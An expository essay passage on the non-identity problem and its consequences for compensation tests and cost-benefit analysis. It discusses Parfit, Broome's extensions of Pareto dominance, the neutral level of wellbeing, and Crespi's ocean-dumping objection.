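Parfit believes that the objection to depletion is just as strong once we see that the choice affects who will exist. He compares two medical programmes, of which a government can afford only one. The first tests pregnant women for a condition that would give their child a disability, and treats it. The second tests women before they conceive, and advises those with a different condition that would cause the same disability to wait two months until it has gone. Either programme would reduce the number of children born with the disability by 1,000 a year. Cancelling the first would leave 1,000 people a year with a disability they would otherwise not have had. Cancelling the second would make nobody worse off in this way, because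 the women who waited would have had different children. Parfit is inclined to judge the programmes equally worthwhile.

A compensation test treats the two programmes very differently. Suppose each person with the disability would accept $200,000 as compensation for it. Cancelling the first programme then imposes losses of $200 million a year on the children, while cancelling the second imposes none.

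Not everyone shares Parfit's intuition. In *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, Boonin (2019) defends his earlier proposal to accept the argument's implausible conclusion, which he finds more satisfactory than rejecting any of its premises. Anyone who agrees with him can regard the test's result for the two programmes as correct.

### What happens to the compensation test

Suppose the present generation and the later one each have a million people, whose wellbeing depends on the policy as follows. The figures are invented.

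| Policy | Each present person | Each later person |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 90 | 80 |
| Depletion | 92 | 30 |

If the same people lived later under both policies, depletion would leave each of them 50 worse off, and it would pass the Kaldor test if the present generation could fully compensate them and still be better off. But the people who would live later under depletion would not exist under conservation, so no sum would count as making them as well off as they would have been otherwise.

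Depletion then passes the test too easily. If the analyst counts only people who exist under both policies, the present generation gains and nobody loses. If the analyst counts existence as a benefit, the later people gain as well. Either way, depletion passes without any compensation, and it would still pass if it left the later people at 5 instead of 30, as long as their lives were worth living.

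Paying compensation can also change who is born. Suppose the community depletes the resources but sets up a fund for later people. It then has to consume less or invest differently, which changes how people live and so which children they have. The fund will pay people who would not have existed under conservation and who might not have existed under depletion without a fund. In the five-step argument, y* was supposed to be the change plus compensation for those it harmed. Here y* contains a different population, so premise 1, that y* is a Pareto improvement on the status quo, no longer has its ordinary meaning.

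Broome finds the same problem in the economics of pollution. Ordinarily, if polluters do not pay for the harm they do, some rearrangement would benefit someone and harm nobody. But the rearrangement moves goods between people, which may change who is born, so the person who was supposed to benefit may never exist. Even R, who paid for a cut in emissions through Q in the earlier example, might exist only because of that cut.

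The difficulty does not affect every loss. People already alive are the same people whichever policy is chosen, so the café owner can still lose from a bypass. Parfit also imagines a technician who lazily fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later. He thinks we can plausibly assume that the same people would have been born in the meantime either way, in which case the technician has harmed the victims in the ordinary sense. The test fails when a policy changes how people live long before the damage arrives, as energy and climate policies do.

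### Pareto dominance with different populations

One response is to extend the Pareto criterion to states with different populations. Broome distinguishes three ways to do this, which differ in whose preferences count. In the table, a state is a whole history of the world. The last column assumes that present people prefer depletion and that later people prefer whichever state they exist in.

| Version | State A dominates state B if | Verdict on Parfit's case |
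|---|---|---|
| Pareto dominance from above | At least one person who exists in A prefers A, and no one who exists in A prefers B | Depletion dominates conservation |
| Pareto dominance from below | At least one person who exists in B prefers A, and no one who exists in B prefers B | Neither dominates |
| Narrow Pareto dominance | At least one person who exists in both prefers A, and no one who exists in both prefers B | Depletion dominates conservation |

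A useful version must never rank A above B and also B above A, or produce a cycle. Dominance from above can rank each of two options above the other. Suppose a railway could take a northern or a southern route, and everyone now alive is indifferent between them. Different people will be born later depending on the route, and they will prefer the route that led to their existence. Each route therefore dominates the other from above. This resembles a Scitovsky reversal, but it comes from a change in the population rather than in the distribution of goods.

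Narrow dominance can be cyclic. Broome's example has three possible people, each of whom would prefer a life of sort f to one of sort e.

| State | Ann | Ben | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e | f | Does not exist |
| 2 | Does not exist | e | f |
| 3 | f | Does not exist | e |

Only Ben exists in both states 1 and 2, and he prefers 1. Only Cat exists in both 2 and 3, and she prefers 2. Only Ann exists in both 3 and 1, and she prefers 3. Under narrow dominance, state 1 therefore ranks above 2, 2 above 3, and 3 above 1, so whichever state a government chooses, another ranks above it. Yet all three states contain one life of each sort, and it is hard to see any reason to rank them differently.

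Dominance from below does better, because people tend to adapt to their circumstances and favour the state they are in. If that is always so, it will never happen that the people in B prefer A while the people in A prefer B, so two states cannot dominate each other. Broome suspects that adaptation might also rule out circles of dominance, but he does not know how to show it, and he would rather not base the idea of efficiency on a contingent fact about human beings. This version also gives little basis for criticising a policy. If even one later person prefers the state she exists in, no alternative without her can dominate it, so a world of unchecked pollution may count as efficient.

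Broome explains in *The Wellbeing of Future Generations* that replacing preferences with wellbeing does not solve the problem. Suppose we say that A is better than B if at least one person has more wellbeing in A and nobody has more in B than in A. B contains Adam at 50 and a million people at 90, while A contains Adam at 51 and a million different people at 20. Under this rule A is better, because Adam gains and the million people at 90 don't exist in A, so they have no wellbeing there to compare. That is plainly wrong, so premise 2, that Pareto improvements make things better, is false under this definition. If we instead require everyone who exists in A to be at least as well off there as in B, the principle may be true, but it applies only when everyone in A also exists in B, which is not the case with the non-identity effect.

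### Matching people by wellbeing

Another repair is to compare the positions people occupy, regardless of who occupies them. Under a criterion that Broome takes from the philosopher Patrick Suppes, state A dominates state B if we can pair each person in A with a person in B so that nobody in A is worse off than their partner and at least one is better off. We can check this by pairing people in order of wellbeing. None of the three states in the cycle dominates another, because each has one life of each sort.

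In Parfit's case, the best-off half of the population has 90 under conservation and 92 under depletion, while the worst-off half has 80 and 30, so neither policy Suppes-dominates the other. But if the present generation conserves the resources and borrows against the future, so that each present person gains 3 and each later person loses 3, the levels become 93 and 77, and this package dominates depletion. Compensation is therefore useful here, even though the later people who pay for it would not have existed under depletion. As before, the compensation must actually be paid, because conservation alone does not dominate depletion.

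If present people had been poorer, at 70 under conservation and 72 under depletion, conservation would dominate without any payment. The later people at 80 under conservation would pair with the present people at 72 under depletion, and the present people at 70 under conservation with the later people at 30 under depletion. This verdict requires an economist to judge whether one person is better off than another, which Kaldor and Hicks wanted to avoid, but not to compare the sizes of gains and losses.

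Broome objects that wellbeing depends partly on a person's nature. Cutting emissions might bring into existence some innately miserable people whom no amount of material goods could raise to the level of even the worst-off person in the polluted world. The cleaner world would then not dominate, although its air is better and its people have just as much of everything else. Broome thinks such a case unlikely. But a single person at the bottom is enough to block dominance, and with two different populations of billions, the worst-off person could easily be in either. Suppes dominance also requires the populations to be the same size, because it pairs each person in one with a person in the other.

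### Judging what later people inherit

Broome's own proposal sets wellbeing aside for later people and looks at the resources available to them. He keeps preferences for "present people", by which he means everyone who will exist whatever we choose, including some who are not yet born. In a preliminary version, A dominates B if it meets two conditions:

- A is a Pareto improvement on B for present people.
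- The total amount of every good that future people consume is no smaller in A than in B.

The second condition concerns totals. If 5 billion future people each eat a kilo of rice, the total is 5 billion kilos, and it would be the same if they divided the rice differently. Public goods and bads count only once, so if people emit 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, the total is 20 billion tonnes however many people suffer from it.

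This version cannot produce contradictory or circular rankings, because the same present people judge every state. Depletion no longer dominates conservation, since it leaves later people with less. But the condition is too strict for climate policy. If the present generation builds fewer roads and more windmills, later people have fewer roads, so the change fails the condition even if later people would much prefer it.

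Broome therefore lets one good make up for another, so the switch from roads to windmills can now pass the test. Under what he calls constrained dominance, A dominates B if A is a Pareto improvement for present people and gives future people a bundle of goods from B's "constraint set". This set contains the bundles that are at least as beneficial to future people as what they get in B, by whatever standard we think right. It must include any bundle that gives them at least as much of every good as B does.

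Broome has to choose a particular standard to show that a carbon price set at the full cost of the damage removes the inefficiency. A bundle of goods meets this standard if someone could divide it among the future people in state B so that none of them would prefer what they have in B. This is another compensation test, and it is strange because it depends on whether goods that one population will use could satisfy a different population that may never exist. The people who will use the goods may have other tastes, and Broome accepts that they might all prefer some other state.

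He also admits a more serious problem, which is that constrained dominance does not guarantee that any future person will be at least as well off as before, and every future person could be worse off. Suppose that without a climate policy, 10 billion future people share goods worth 1,000 billion units, or 100 each. With the policy, 20 billion future people share 1,100 billion units, or 55 each. The policy still dominates if it is also a Pareto improvement for present people.

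Broome still thinks the idea has some use. It shows that present people can respond to climate change without a sacrifice while leaving resources that are at least as beneficial, and he suggests that assumptions about how policies affect population growth might support stronger conclusions. Adding a requirement that resources per person not fall would count against any policy that adds people without adding resources in proportion, even if everyone would have an excellent life. Deciding whether 20 billion people with 55 each are better or worse than 10 billion with 100 each requires a view about the value of a larger population.

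### Valuing a larger population

Governments usually avoid the question by ignoring the people their policies add to the population. Analysts count the lives a safety measure saves, but not the children the survivors later have. Broome's other example is NICE, the British body that assesses medical treatments. It counts the extra years a treatment gives patients, but assigns no value to the lives of children conceived through IVF.

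He thinks this practice rests on a common intuition that adding a person is neither good nor bad in itself, as long as their wellbeing falls within a wide range. The philosopher Jan Narveson described this as being "neutral about making happy people". Adding figures to Broome's example shows why the intuition does not support the practice.

| State | Four existing people | Possible fifth person |
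|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 60, 60, 60 | Does not exist |
| B | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 20 |
| C | 60, 60, 60, 50 | 50 |

An analyst who ignores the fifth person will rank A above C, because one person has 10 less in C and nobody else the analyst counts is affected. But C is better than B, because the same five people have more wellbeing in total and share it more equally. It follows that A is better than B, which contradicts the intuition that adding someone at 20 makes the world neither better nor worse.

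A stronger form of the intuition, that adding a person is exactly as good as not adding one, is easier to refute. If adding someone at welfare level 20 and adding the same person at level 50 were both as good as adding nobody, they would be as good as each other, but adding the person at 50 is obviously better.

Broome's preferred approach adds up how far each person's wellbeing exceeds a fixed neutral level u:

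V = (w₁ − u) + (w₂ − u) + … + (wₙ − u).

Adding someone makes the world better if their wellbeing is above u and worse if it is below. A rival theory ranks populations by average wellbeing. If we treat the units in the climate example as wellbeing and count only the future people, the two theories give different rankings.

| Theory | 10 billion people at 100 | 20 billion people at 55 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
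| Average wellbeing | 100 | 55 | Smaller population |
| Sum with neutral level 0 | 1,000 billion | 1,100 billion | Larger population |
| Sum with neutral level 20 | 800 billion | 700 billion | Smaller population |

The sums are equal at a neutral level of 10. If the neutral level is 0, where 0 means a life with nothing good or bad in it, then any population with excellent lives is worse than some larger population with barely good ones. Parfit called this conclusion repugnant, and few philosophers accept it. A higher neutral level avoids it, but then adding people whose lives are slightly good makes the world worse. The average theory has a different odd implication, that whether it is good to add someone today depends on how well people lived in the Stone Age.

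There may be no exact neutral level. If every level from 0 to 20 is equally defensible, Broome suggests calling one population better only if it is better at all of them. Neither population in the table then counts as better. This may be the honest conclusion, but it means that adding people can stop a definite loss from making an outcome worse. In the earlier example, C would no longer be worse than A, although the fourth person has lost 10 and the added person was supposed to make no difference.

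These disputes do not affect cases in which the number of people stays the same, because subtracting u from every life lowers both totals by the same amount. Parfit's own principle for these cases is that an outcome is bad if the people in it have worse lives than other people could have had in their place. This gives a reason against depletion that does not depend on anyone having a complaint. It also makes the compensation test unnecessary, since we can compare the wellbeing of the two populations directly.

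### Whether existence can benefit someone

A compensation test could still apply to these choices if coming into existence is a gain that people would pay for. Parfit calls the question of whether it is a gain difficult, and considers both answers. One argument that it is not a gain is that we benefit from something only if the alternative would have been worse for us. Never existing would not have been worse for us, because there would have been no "us".

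Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Person-Affecting Paretian Egalitarianism with Variable Population Size*, assume that existence can be better or worse for a person than non-existence, and they set the zero of their scale where the two are equally good. Creating someone at level 1, without affecting anyone else, is then a Pareto improvement. But they hold that nobody can wrong a person by failing to create that person. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, illustrates this view with Eve, who would have sixty years of happiness if someone pressed a button. If nobody presses it, Eve never exists and so can't complain, and Pummer says there can be no "ghostly" complaints.

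An analyst can consistently count existence as a gain to those who come to exist and count nothing as a loss to those who do not. But a compensation test that does both can approve both a change and its reversal. If present people are nearly indifferent between two policies that would create different people, moving from one to the other passes because of the gains to the people it creates, and moving back passes for the same reason.

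Some economists count existence as a benefit. Bryan Caplan, in a book quoted in *Is it inherently good to have a child?* (2013), calls the child "the clearest beneficiary of any life-giving technology". The philosopher David Benatar holds that coming into existence is always a serious harm, a view Caplan regards as neither plausible nor popular. If Benatar is right, no payment could make up for being born, and the test would reject any policy that adds people.

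Robin Hanson goes further than Caplan and treats the benefit as a sum of money. In *Robust Efficient Fertility*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that in today's rich world almost all descendants would pay more to exist than it costs to create them, so having children is economically efficient. Parents and children could in principle make a deal, but the child cannot agree in advance, so parents could publish the terms and other people could bet on whether the child, as an adult, would approve of those terms. In *Win Win Babies as Infrastructure* he suggests that children could repay the cost of creating and raising them through debts or something like shares in their earnings.

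Unlike most of the payments in this debate, the child's would be made, and the child could later say whether the bargain was a good one. But the child's willingness to pay puts hardly any limit on the terms, because people who compare harsh terms with non-existence will accept nearly anything that leaves their lives worth living. Suppose a child costs $300,000 to raise and would as an adult rather give up $500,000 than never have lived. A debt of $490,000 would pass the test as easily as one of $310,000. The depletion case has the same problem, with the present generation in the parent's place.

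In Parfit's example, a fourteen-year-old girl can have a child now, who will have a poor start in life, or wait several years and have a different child with a better start. Either child might gladly pay to exist, so either choice could pass a compensation test. To explain why she should wait, we have to compare how well the two children's lives would go. The amounts they would pay are a poor substitute, because those also depend on how much money each child would have. A child born to rich parents could offer more for an equally happy life.

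### Crespi's objection to cost-benefit analysis

The legal scholar Gregory Crespi thinks that willingness to pay for existence invalidates cost-benefit analysis altogether. In *The Fatal Flaw of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2008), he imagines that the United States dumps its high-level radioactive waste in the Pacific in steel barrels. This would save billions of dollars a year, and the barrels would leak only after a few centuries. An ordinary analysis compares the contaminated world with one in which the same people live without the contamination. Crespi objects that no policy could produce that second world, because by the time the barrels leaked, everyone alive would owe their existence to the dumping.

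If analysts use the alternative those people really had, non-existence, their willingness to pay for the policy is enormous and far outweighs its effects on the living. But the same is true of safe storage and of every other policy. In *Would it be Unethical to Dump Radioactive Wastes in the Ocean?* (2008), Crespi calls any policy "self-validating" because the people it creates would approve of it. Counting the people whom a policy prevents from existing does not help. Every policy prevents countless possible people from existing, and they would all oppose it, so the test would reject every policy.

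Crespi considers two ways to avoid the problem. Analysts could discount the benefits of existence until they disappear, but this would need rates in the high hundreds of per cent a year, because some of the new people will be born within a few years. Or they could count only people who already exist, which he finds slightly better because it is more candid. Either approach favours dumping the waste. He concludes that analysts should abandon cost-benefit analysis in its current form. *The Endogeneity Problem in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2010) is a little milder, and allows that supplementing cost-benefit analysis with other ethical criteria may be enough.

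In an earlier work, *What's Wrong With Dumping Radioactive Wastes in the Ocean?*, Crespi counted future people indirectly. He wrote that if enough people now alive care strongly about their descendants, a government should respect that preference and not dump the waste. But then how much a disaster counts would depend on how much people alive today mind it.

Eric Posner, who with Adler had defended cost-benefit analysis as a guide to overall wellbeing, replied briefly to Crespi in a letter. For ordinary regulations, he saw little reason to think it matters morally which of two groups of people comes into existence, so the two groups should cancel out. Crespi answers that the benefits do not offset one another, because everyone who comes to exist gains.

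That answer is wrong about what has to cancel, because an analyst choosing between two policies needs only the difference between their totals, and a benefit that is equally large under both drops out. Suppose a million later people will live under either policy, and each would pay $2 million to exist. Dumping saves the present generation $5 billion and does $10,000 of damage to each later person.

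| Policy | Value of existence | Saving to the living | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe storage | $2,000 billion | 0 | 0 | $2,000 billion |
| Dumping | $2,000 billion | $5 billion | −$10 billion | $1,995 billion |

Safe storage is better by $5 billion, the figure an ordinary analysis would reach by pretending that the same people live in both worlds. The pretence is harmless here if we accept Parfit's principle about equal numbers. Parfit says that people who share his view can talk of harming future people as a convenient shorthand. But the $10 billion measures how much worse off one group of people would be than a different group would have been, so the analyst can no longer describe it as compensation that anyone could owe.

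The reply fails when the policies lead to different numbers of people. If dumping led to 1 per cent more future people, valuing their existence at what they would pay for it would add about $20 billion to the benefits of dumping, putting it nearly $15 billion ahead of safe storage. An analyst who left out those extra lives would favour safe storage instead.

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit describes a more extreme change in the number of people. Everyone alive chooses to live for a thousand years in a way that leaves them unable to have children, and human history ends when they die. If they all gain, this is a Pareto improvement for everyone who will ever exist. There are no losers to compensate, but many people would still think something of great value had been lost.
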